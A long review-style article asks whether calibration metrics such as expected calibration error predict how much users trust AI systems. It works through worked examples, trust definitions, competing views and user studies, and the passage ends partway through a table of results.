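# Can calibration metrics such as ECE predict which systems users perceive as trustworthy?

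## What calibration scores measure and what trust means

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems attach a probability to their output. A weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, an image classifier labels a scan with a probability of 0.92, and a chatbot may answer "about 80%" when a user asks how sure it is. This number, or the words used in its place, is the system's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and observed frequencies. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize how far a system is from perfect calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is the best possible score.

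Meteorologists were already grading probability forecasts in the 1950s. Calibration became widely studied in deep learning after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones. On one image-labelling test, a 110-layer network was more accurate than a five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above the share of images it labelled correctly. One reason the paper gives for studying calibration is that good confidence estimates provide "a valuable extra bit of information to establish trustworthiness with ...". This could be a prediction about how users will react or a claim about what a system needs in order to deserve their trust, and the two are easy to confuse.

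### Calibration and ECE

Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Take all the answers with confidence $p$, and a share $p$ of them should be right. The condition is about groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong and has no frequency of its own to compare with anything.

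No finite test can check the condition at every value of $p$, because a confidence such as 0.8137 may appear only once. Evaluators therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, since the system was right less often than its probabilities implied, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

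ECE turns the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$; acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Each bin's gap is weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Because the formula takes absolute values, overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. The choice of bins affects the result and is one of several sources of error in estimating ECE from data.

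### Three systems that are right equally often

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right.

System A assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 35 are right. Its accuracy is therefore 80% in the first group and 70% in the second. Confidence and accuracy differ by ten points in each group, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. System A is overconfident in the 90% group and underconfident in the 60% group.

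System B gives every answer a confidence of 75%. Its reliability diagram has one point, which lies on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0. But these confidence scores don't help a user tell which 25 answers are wrong.

System C reports 80% confidence in each of its 75 right answers and 60% in each of its 25 wrong ones. Accuracy is therefore 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, which gives gaps of 0.20 and 0.60. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, the worst of the three systems. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could use the confidence scores to keep all the right answers and discard the wrong ones.

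System C has discrimination, which System B lacks. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a win, and random guessing scores 0.5. System C scores a perfect 1, System B scores 0.5, and System A scores only 0.57.

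The difference matters when users rely on confidence to decide which answers to check. A user who double-checks every answer with a confidence below 70% would make 25 checks with System C, and each would catch an error. With System A, the same user would make 50 checks, catch 15 errors and miss 10. No cut-off would help with System B, because the user would have to check either every answer or none.

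Forecasters have known about systems like System B for a long time. Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* (2022), an explainer from a Google research group, gives the example of a place where it rains on half the days of the year. A constant forecast of 50% there is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. According to ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (2026), published on a machine-learning conference's blog track, papers from around the 1980s already used such a forecaster to warn that calibration is not enough. The warning became less common once deep learning researchers adopted calibration, and papers began to motivate it with uses it does not cover, such as handing a doubtful diagnosis over to a doctor, which requires discrimination.

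Calibration is still useful because, according to the same article, it lets people estimate a system's average performance without knowing any right answers. System B's user can expect about 25 errors in the next hundred similar questions and plan for them. Someone who takes System C's numbers literally will expect 15 of its 25 answers at 60% confidence to be right, when all 25 are wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider the AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on the ranking, so adding ten points to every confidence leaves it unchanged. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that discrimination determines performance on individual cases. Which property matters more depends largely on whether anyone has an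 answer key. A developer with a few hundred checked answers can repair System C by relabelling 80% as 100% and 60% as 0%, which preserves the ranking and reduces the ECE to 0. Relabelling cannot repair System B, because its confidences do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A member of the public using a finished product usually has no answer key and must rely on the confidences as given, so miscalibration harms that person in a way the AUROC does not measure.

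The Brier score improves with both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out how it splits in two when a system uses only $K$ different confidence values:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(c_k - a_k)^2 \; + \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

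In this formula, $c_k$ is one of the confidence values, $n_k$ is the number of answers with that confidence, $a_k$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The sum on the left is the calibration part, which is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The sum on the right is the refinement part, which shrinks as the answers in each group come closer to being all correct or all incorrect. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, credits the split to the meteorologist Sanders in 1963. It credits DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983 with extending the split to proper scoring rules, which are scores that forecasters cannot expect to improve by misstating their beliefs.

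| System | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.185 |
| B: always 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| C: 80% if right, 60% if wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0 |

ECE ranks the systems B, A, C from best to worst, AUROC ranks them C, A, B, and the Brier score ranks them C, B, A. System A has a worse Brier score than System B because its slight discrimination improves the score by less than its miscalibration worsens it.

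In real systems, too, the source of confidence with the better ECE can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares two sources of confidence for five language models from the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions. The first is the model's own wording, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea" that the researchers mapped to probabilities, and the second is the agreement among ten answers to the same question. The wording had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and only half the resolution (how far the accuracy of the confidence groups spreads around the overall average). The models got about 28% of these questions right, and calibrated verbal confidence never went above 50% in nine of the ten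 combinations of model and task. It stayed close to the average, much as System B does. These are small models, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones, but it will still be mathematically possible for a better ECE to come with lower resolution.

Other results resemble System C's. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination together with high ECE in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ECE improved as the models got smaller while the Brier score got worse, so someone choosing a model by ECE alone would have picked the smallest.

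ECE can also improve a great deal while the forecasts hardly change. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a network that predicts rain. Its ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008, but its accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 79.7%, and its Brier score improved by about 7%, from 0.153 to 0.142. Experiments that show people a model before and after recalibration often compare forecasts that are about this similar, so it would not be surprising if users failed to notice the difference.

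### Reported trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in AI research comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as a behaviour that trust encourages but does not determine. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

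Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. The most popular scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve items, seven worded positively ("the system is dependable") and five negatively. It treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that trust and distrust were separate factors. A study that averages all twelve items could therefore miss a change that lowers distrust without affecting trust. Many studies ask only one question. Nizri and colleagues, for example, had participants rate the model's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 after every scenario, which is quick but cannot distinguish the two factors.

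Reliance is behavior, such as whether people accept a system's answers, reject them or bet money on them. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses two measures of acceptance, which can give different results for the same person. Agreement percentage is the share of all trials in which the person's final choice matches the AI's. Switch percentage is the share of trials with initial disagreement in which the person changes to the AI's choice. Someone who already agrees with the AI on 70 of 100 cases and switches on 15 of the remaining 30 has an agreement percentage of 85 and a switch percentage of 50. Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard switch percentage as the stricter measure, because agreeing with an AI takes no trust when you had already reached the same answer.

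For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. A house buyer who guesses $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

None of these counts shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Judging that requires knowing which advice was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the traditional definitions, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the person's ability to tell one situation from another. For example, a person who accepts 75 of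 System B's 100 answers at random matches its 75% accuracy, but can still expect to accept about 19 wrong answers.

Bets are a third way to measure trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a question, an AI answer and a confidence level. They judged whether the answer was correct and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement. The researchers preferred bets to ratings because they wanted crowd workers to think hard, and because people's reports about trust differ from what they do. However, a participant who is certain that the AI is wrong can also bet 10 cents. A high bet therefore shows that someone feels able to judge whether the AI is right, which is related to trusting its answers but not the same.

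How researchers measure trust can change what they appear to find. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe two experiments on explaining AI decisions. Researchers concluded that explanations raised trust in the experiment that counted how often people went along with the AI, but left it unchanged in the one that used a questionnaire. The paper also cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were then equally likely to rely on all of them.

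A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not users trust it. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a stated requirement for the system, such as giving correct answers or treating groups of people equally. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfill it, so the same system can be trustworthy to some contracts and not others. Testing this doesn't require a user who trusts the system, because an examiner can measure accuracy without risking anything on the outcome.

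Their account of the contract of correctness applies directly to Systems B and C. They argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, which is different from knowing that its average accuracy is high. This access is nearly the same thing as discrimination. In a footnote, they name calibrated probabilities as one way to give users this access, but System B is a counterexample, because calibrated probabilities provide it only if they also vary with the chance of being right.

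### Calibrated trust and calibrated models

In research on trust, "calibration" has a different meaning. Lee and See define it as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. Their diagram also has a diagonal, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Points below it represent too little trust, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust while people use a system, defines the gap at time $t$ as $\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$, the estimate of human trust minus the estimate of machine trustworthiness. Trust counts as well calibrated while the gap stays within a threshold that the designer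 picks.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, a definition that doesn't involve users. Calibrated trust is a property of a person in relation to a system, and either can exist without the other. A user who has worked out that System C is always wrong when it reports 60% confidence can rely on it without error, even though its ECE is 0.30. Another user may overtrust System B by treating all its answers as certain, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

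Trust and accuracy also have different units. Confidence and accuracy are both proportions, so one can be subtracted from the other, but trust on a seven-point scale and accuracy in per cent have no common zero, so nobody can say that a 5 "matches" 75%. In practice, researchers instead change the system and observe whether trust changes with it. Jacovi and Miller propose this as a test for "warranted" trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. They suggest measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. If people trust a model because of its attractive interface, making its predictions worse will not change their trust, and that trust was unwarranted even if the model was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that varying the system's trustworthiness was the most common design, for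 example with systems of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliability. Most such studies then asked people for ratings, and only about 26% used measures of behaviour.

Lee and See also have a counterpart for discrimination, which they call the resolution of trust. It describes how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. Their related notion of specificity describes whether trust follows the system's changes from one function or moment to the next. Like System B, a person could have the right amount of trust on average but spread it evenly over good and bad answers.

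Both kinds of calibration need someone who can judge whether an answer was right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many real decisions can't be judged this way. In their example, a hiker at a foggy fork follows a tool's advice to take the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the storm and is hurt. It is easy to check whether the advice about distance was correct, but much harder to judge whether the hiker was right to follow it, and neither ECE nor a trust gap would help with that judgment.

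### Predicting trust and justifying it

The title question contains two questions, and they call for different evidence.

Testing whether ECE predicts trust takes experiments that change a system's calibration, hold its accuracy steady and record what users report and do. ECE can affect users only through what they see, which is a practical obstacle to any strong effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities inside a language model from the confidence it puts into words, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Users see only the text. The confidence stated there also depends on how the model is asked for it. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of the five labels, the two sets of answers barely correlated (0.13). The public cannot simply look up the score either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der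 Wense found no calibration results in the documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A survey of users cannot settle whether a low ECE justifies trust, since people may trust a bad system or avoid a good one. A low ECE supports an expectation about average performance, such as 25 errors in the next hundred answers, provided the coming questions resemble those in the test. It does not by itself justify relying on a particular answer, because System B has a perfect score and assigns 75% confidence to every answer, right or wrong.

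## Four views on whether calibration earns trust

Researchers give roughly four answers to whether calibration earns trust. Some think it does. Others think trust depends on what users notice, such as how sure a system sounds. A third group wants systems to adjust their probabilities to suit the people who read them, even if this worsens ordinary calibration. A fourth holds that no score computed over a dataset can justify trust in a single prediction. Papers often draw on more than one of these views.

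### Honest probabilities earn trust

People can work with a system that makes mistakes if they know when mistakes are likely. Guo and colleagues made this case for calibration in 2017 with two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its detection network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a doctor should take over when a diagnosis network has low confidence. They also thought calibration would help ordinary users, because humans have "a natural cognitive intuition for probabilities". Users could then understand a probability even when nobody could explain how the network had reached its answer.

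An ICLR Blogposts article quotes the passage about the car and the diagnosis as typical of how deep learning papers motivate calibration, and objects that both examples depend mainly on discrimination. Both examples describe selective classification, in which a system keeps the cases it will probably get right and abstains on the rest. In the article's own example, an image classifier is right half the time. It has 90% confidence on half of the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 70% confidence on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. As with System C, the confidence scores are useful despite poor calibration, because a cut-off at 80% confidence keeps the half it classifies more accurately and raises accuracy on the images it keeps from 50% to 80%.

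Calibration does help with choosing the cut-off. Suppose a hospital wants 80% accuracy, has no checked answers, and takes this classifier's confidence scores literally. Average confidence over all the images is 80%, so the hospital lets the classifier decide every image and gets 50% accuracy. Guo and colleagues' medical example therefore supports a weaker claim: a hospital can use calibrated confidence to estimate how many errors to expect among the cases it leaves to the classifier, although calibration does not identify the doubtful patients.

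The article also explains how calibration and discrimination came to be confused. In the 2000s most calibration research dealt with yes-or-no predictions, and researchers routinely measured discrimination and added calibration to it. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers with many possible labels and calibrated the probability that the chosen label was right. The usual performance score for such classifiers, the share of correct labels, does not measure how well confidence identifies the errors. The word "overconfident" added to the confusion, because in everyday speech it describes someone's attitude in a particular situation. One later paper warns of a dark-skinned patient with a 40% risk of cancer whom a model declares healthy with 98% confidence. A model could make that terrible error about one patient and still have an excellent ECE.

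Recent papers apply the same motivation to language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that we can answer the practical question "should we trust this output?" with calibration but not with accuracy. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because it flags its errors. The ability to flag errors is again mostly discrimination, which System B lacks despite its perfect calibration. They also count a model that hedges on every response as a calibration failure, though by their own definition such a model could be perfectly calibrated too.

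Advocates of calibration do not all defend ECE. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, trust demands reliability, and reliability depends on calibration. But they use the word for four kinds of match between a model and the world:

- the model's confidence matches how often its claims are correct;
- its outputs match a distribution the user asked for (some models, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, say 7 more than 60% of the time);
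- its answers cover the range of valid answers;
- its estimate of its own competence matches its actual performance, which matters when an AI agent must decide whether to act, look something up or ask for help.

ECE in its usual form measures only how well confidence matches correctness, and Hu and colleagues call such metrics "increasingly insufficient". *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) adds that users should require more certainty for a high-risk task than for a low-risk one, but ECE does not account for stakes. Someone could therefore believe that calibration in this broad sense earns trust and still expect ECE to predict trust poorly.

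Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith argue that people "need to be able to trust" what AIs tell them as these systems become more capable and influential. They add that because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all later ones. They want Claude to hold uncertainty that fits the evidence and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. ECE cannot show which of these standards a model has failed, because a model that is sincerely overconfident can get the same score as one that exaggerates its confidence.

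The argument is strongest for confident errors. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses the term "False Trust" for cases where people accept a wrong prediction because the system expressed high confidence, as when a developer accepts insecure code. Trust may fall sharply if the developer later discovers the flaw. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors reduced people's bets on later answers. A calibrated system still makes such errors, but only as often as its probabilities imply. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that if people trust a calibrated model more readily, its remaining miscalibration on unfamiliar questions could do more harm than the same error from a visibly overconfident model. The study had no human participants, so the extra trust is an assumption.

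### Trust follows what users can see

Other researchers start from the user, who sees an answer and perhaps a confidence score. Over time the user may also learn how often the system is right.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration, but they cite research that supports this view. The research suggests that people trust a model more when it appears more confident. They tend to act on wrong answers that are stated confidently and double-check right answers that are stated hesitantly.

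If trust rises with stated confidence, ECE leaves out what users respond to, because it ignores whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. For example, three systems that are each right 75% of the time might always state 85%, 75% and 65% confidence, respectively. Their ECEs would be 0.10, 0 and 0.10. Users would trust the 85% system most, the perfectly calibrated 75% system less and the 65% system least, even though the first and last have the same ECE.

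Suppose instead that users judge systems by how often they are right. All three systems are right equally often, so users should trust them equally, and ECE again makes no difference. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Rechkemmer and Yin that fits this account. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed substantially influenced trust, while the confidence attached to each prediction had very little influence. Nizri and colleagues' own participants reported no more trust in a recalibrated model than in the original.

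These two versions of the view seem to contradict each other, since confidence drives trust in one and hardly matters in the other. But they may be about different kinds of confidence. A percentage printed next to a classifier's label is easy to ignore, whereas a chatbot's confident tone is part of the answer itself, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

Fluency could mislead users in a similar way. A language model can write smoothly about both facts and inventions, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of legal answers that cite made-up cases with complete confidence. A reader who does not know the law has little except the prose to judge by. Adding a confidence number might not help much. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's stated confidence may be "learned rhetoric" with little connection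 to its internal uncertainty, and that users may overtrust a precise number even when calibration is good on average. The paper lists these warnings among its limitations and did not test them on users, but they are plausible because a figure like "87%" looks like a measurement even when it isn't one.

Someone who holds this view can accept that confident errors reduce trust in a system. But users can react only to the errors they discover, while ECE is computed from all of them. ECE also penalizes underconfidence as heavily as overconfidence, though a correct answer given with too low a probability would very likely upset a user less than a confident answer that turned out to be false.

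### Probabilities should fit their readers

In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman discusses two statements from theoretical work that seem to make calibration sufficient for good decisions. Both amount to the claim that the best policy is to treat a calibrated prediction as correct and act on it. She points out that this holds for a decision-maker who knows nothing about the case except the prediction. A doctor usually knows more, perhaps from talking to the patient or noticing their mood. Hospitals keep doctors involved partly for that reason, and if nobody expected doctors to add anything, hospitals could automate the decision.

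A calibrated probability can be hard to use well when the person has information of their own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even a rational person might sometimes need to put less trust in predictions with higher confidence, and proposes fitting the system's confidence to the person's own. Nizri and colleagues suggest adjusting the displayed probability for how people read it. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, a system with an 80% chance of being right would display 90%.

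*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the most general argument for this view. A displayed probability both describes the model and influences the person who reads it, and the best number for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The paper applies this to teaching. To be calibrated, a model that is right more than 90% of the time must output extreme probabilities on most cases. A perfect model would output only 0% or 100%, which gives learners the answer but doesn't show them how hard the case was. Novices, who already tend to be too certain, might also copy the model's certainty. In the experiment, people learning to recognize cancerous cells became better calibrated after seeing a model's original, overly cautious probabilities, but not after seeing a recalibrated version of the same model. The experiment measured the learners' own judgment once the AI was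 gone, so it does not show which version they trusted more.

On this view, a good display may have a bad ECE by design. If a system shows 90% confidence for a group of answers and 80% of them are right, ECE counts a ten-point gap, even if every reader judges the answers' reliability correctly.

It is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence a system displays. Nizri and colleagues' correction raises high probabilities. They also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate final decisions with an AI that overstated its confidence. The cell experiment favored lower confidence, and the warning about overtrusting precise numbers also suggests showing less certainty. These recommendations do not strictly conflict, because a display that helps someone decide now may be poor for learning. But a public chatbot serves people with both needs, and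 its designers cannot easily determine how each user interprets a percentage. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the distortion varies with the task, the individual and the culture.

Displaying 90% for an 80% chance also raises a question of honesty. Askell and Carlsmith's rule against conveying more confidence than a model has could count against it, but could also count in favor if what matters is the belief the reader ends up with. The second reading fails when someone takes the number literally, as software or a statistically trained user is likely to do.

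### One prediction and the average

The remaining view concerns justification. It would stand even if everyone read probabilities perfectly and had complete faith in calibrated systems.

ICLR Blogposts sets out the mathematical reason. Write $p$ for the confidence a system states and $c$ for everything it was told about a case. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid p) = \sum_{c} P(\text{right} \mid c)\,P(c \mid p)$$

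Calibration requires a fraction $p$ of the answers given with confidence $p$ to be correct. That fraction is an average over all the cases that receive the same confidence, and those cases can have very different chances of being correct. Suppose half of the answers stated at 80% are certain to be right and the other half have a 60% chance. The group is perfectly calibrated, but 80% is the wrong probability for every answer in it.

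Evaluators do not define calibration case by case, which would require $P(\text{right} \mid c)$ to equal $p$ for each case $c$. The article explains that they would need several outcomes for the same case. For a rain forecast, they would have to replay the same day repeatedly to see how often it rained.

Hullman notes that several predictors can all be calibrated and still give the same individual different probabilities. For the image classifier that is right half the time, one confidence model could assign 50% to every image. Another could assign 60% to one half of the images and 40% to the other, and be correct about both averages. A third could divide the images differently, into a half where the classifier is right 80% of the time and a half where it is right 20% of the time, and assign those percentages. All three models have an ECE of 0. Yet they could give the same image 50%, 40%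 and 80% respectively, and their ECE scores would be no reason to prefer any of these numbers.

Hullman adds that some algorithms stay calibrated over a sequence of predictions even when an adversary picks the outcomes to defeat them, and that they can do this by adding noise to their predictions. An algorithm can therefore be calibrated over the whole sequence by keeping track of past predictions and outcomes, without any insight into the next case.

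This matters most to people who must answer for individual decisions. A doctor accused of negligence may have to show that, given the information available, there was no better or less harmful choice for this patient. Evidence that the hospital's model is correct in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence does not show that.

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) makes a related argument about risk scores and fairness in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Hu argues that each person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and that calibration within some of them cannot settle which frequency applies to that person. This is a reply to the view, held by many writers, that if scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for a person from any of them.

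The natural reply is that people usually rely on a system repeatedly. If the system is calibrated and the questions stay similar, a user who accepts every answer stated at 90% confidence will get a correct answer nine times out of ten. I would not dismiss this long-run reliability as second best, since insurers and weather forecasters have nothing better.

Still, the justification applies to the policy, and it gives less support to someone who faces one irreversible decision and has reason to think the case is unusual.

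### Where the views conflict

The claim that calibration earns trust is partly descriptive, that people will trust calibrated systems, and partly normative, that they would be right to. The view that trust follows what users can see conflicts only with the descriptive part, while the argument about single predictions is an objection only to the normative part. Someone can therefore consistently believe that users ignore calibration and that a good score would not justify relying on a particular answer. Someone can also consistently believe that calibration wins people's trust and that they then trust individual answers too much.

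The views' predictions about behavior differ most on whether changing ECE changes trust when accuracy stays the same. If calibrated probabilities earn trust, recalibrating an overconfident system should eventually increase trust. If users trust systems that seem confident, recalibration should reduce trust because the system expresses less confidence. If users judge by accuracy alone, trust should not change.

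Whether calibration earns trust depends largely on whether users notice miscalibration. Out of 20 answers stated with 90% confidence, a calibrated system gets 18 right on average, and an overconfident one that is right 80% of the time gets 16. Chance often moves either count by one or two, so a short trial will not reliably reveal the difference. Users seem to notice miscalibration more often when they have help. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), about 76% of participants who had support in judging an underconfident AI recognized the problem, significantly more than without support. Support also lowered trust in an overconfident AI. This suggests that people care about calibration once they can see it, but most products offer no such support.

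The views also differ on how people read probabilities. Guo and colleagues assumed that people have a natural intuition for them, while Nizri and colleagues' correction assumes that people systematically distort them. Ordinary calibration is a sensible target for a display if the intuition is good, but designers have a reason to depart from it if the distortion is large and similar across people.

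Recalibrating a system could help people reject more wrong answers without changing their trust ratings, or it could raise those ratings without improving their decisions. Those who want to adjust probabilities to suit the people reading them care mainly about decisions, so unchanged trust ratings would not count against their view.

Experiments on users can help with all of these disagreements, but they cannot settle what a dataset shows about one case. Even if every participant trusted the system with the lowest ECE, that would not show whether the frequency behind its 80% prediction applied to the next patient.

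## Whether a better calibration score raises reported trust

Two teams changed a system's calibration while keeping its accuracy the same or nearly the same, and asked people how much they trusted it. Neither found a significant change in reported trust, although in one experiment people relied on the versions very differently. A third team reports results that seem to favor calibration, but its experiment varied something other than calibration.

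### Trust ratings when accuracy stays the same

Nizri and colleagues trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. They tried four ways of recalibrating the networks and chose isotonic regression. This method replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed at about that level in separate data, and it never reverses the order of two cases. It cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Accuracy barely changed on either task (80.5% to 80.6% for loans).

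Each participant then worked with one of five versions:

- the original network;
- the recalibrated network;
- the recalibrated network with a further correction for how people weigh probabilities;
- the original network with the same correction;
- a control, with probabilities like those of the corrected, recalibrated network but with outcomes picked at random.

Thirty people used each version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task, and each person saw 20 scenarios. In the rain task they imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw only the forecast, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained and rated the model's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. In the loan task they played loan officers. They read about the borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the model's prediction and could revise the rating. A rating of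 5 added 10 cents to their bonus if the borrower repaid and subtracted 10 cents if the borrower defaulted. The average bonus was 31 cents.

The control got the lowest trust ratings in both tasks. Ratings for the other four versions did not differ significantly from one another, and trust did not change significantly between the first scenario and the last.

The low ratings for the control show that people were not clicking at random. But the control had other flaws besides poor calibration. If it rains on half the days whatever the forecast, a forecast of 94% has a calibration gap of 44 points, but the forecasts are also no more accurate than chance and don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A plot of trust against ECE for all five versions might show a relationship, but it would be due mostly to the control.

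In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues varied an AI's stated confidence but kept its accuracy at 70%. The paper is an earlier version of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*. Participants judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people could do correctly 65.1% of the time without help. They chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on which of three groups of 42 participants saw it. Participants rated their trust after ten photos and then did 30 more.

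The table also includes a second experiment, in which the researchers told people about the AI's calibration and gave them feedback.

| | No notice: 60% confidence | No notice: 70% | No notice: 80% | Notice and feedback: 60% | Notice and feedback: 70% | Notice and feedback: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in predictions (1–7) | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |
| Trust in confidence scores (1–7) | 4.91 | 5.11 | 4.92 | 4.26 | 4.92 | 4.18 |
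| Trust in overall capability (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.19 | 5.22 | 4.28 | 4.91 | 4.21 |
| Adoption rate (%) | 40.5 | 57.0 | 69.6 | 44.9 | 58.8 | 46.1 |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

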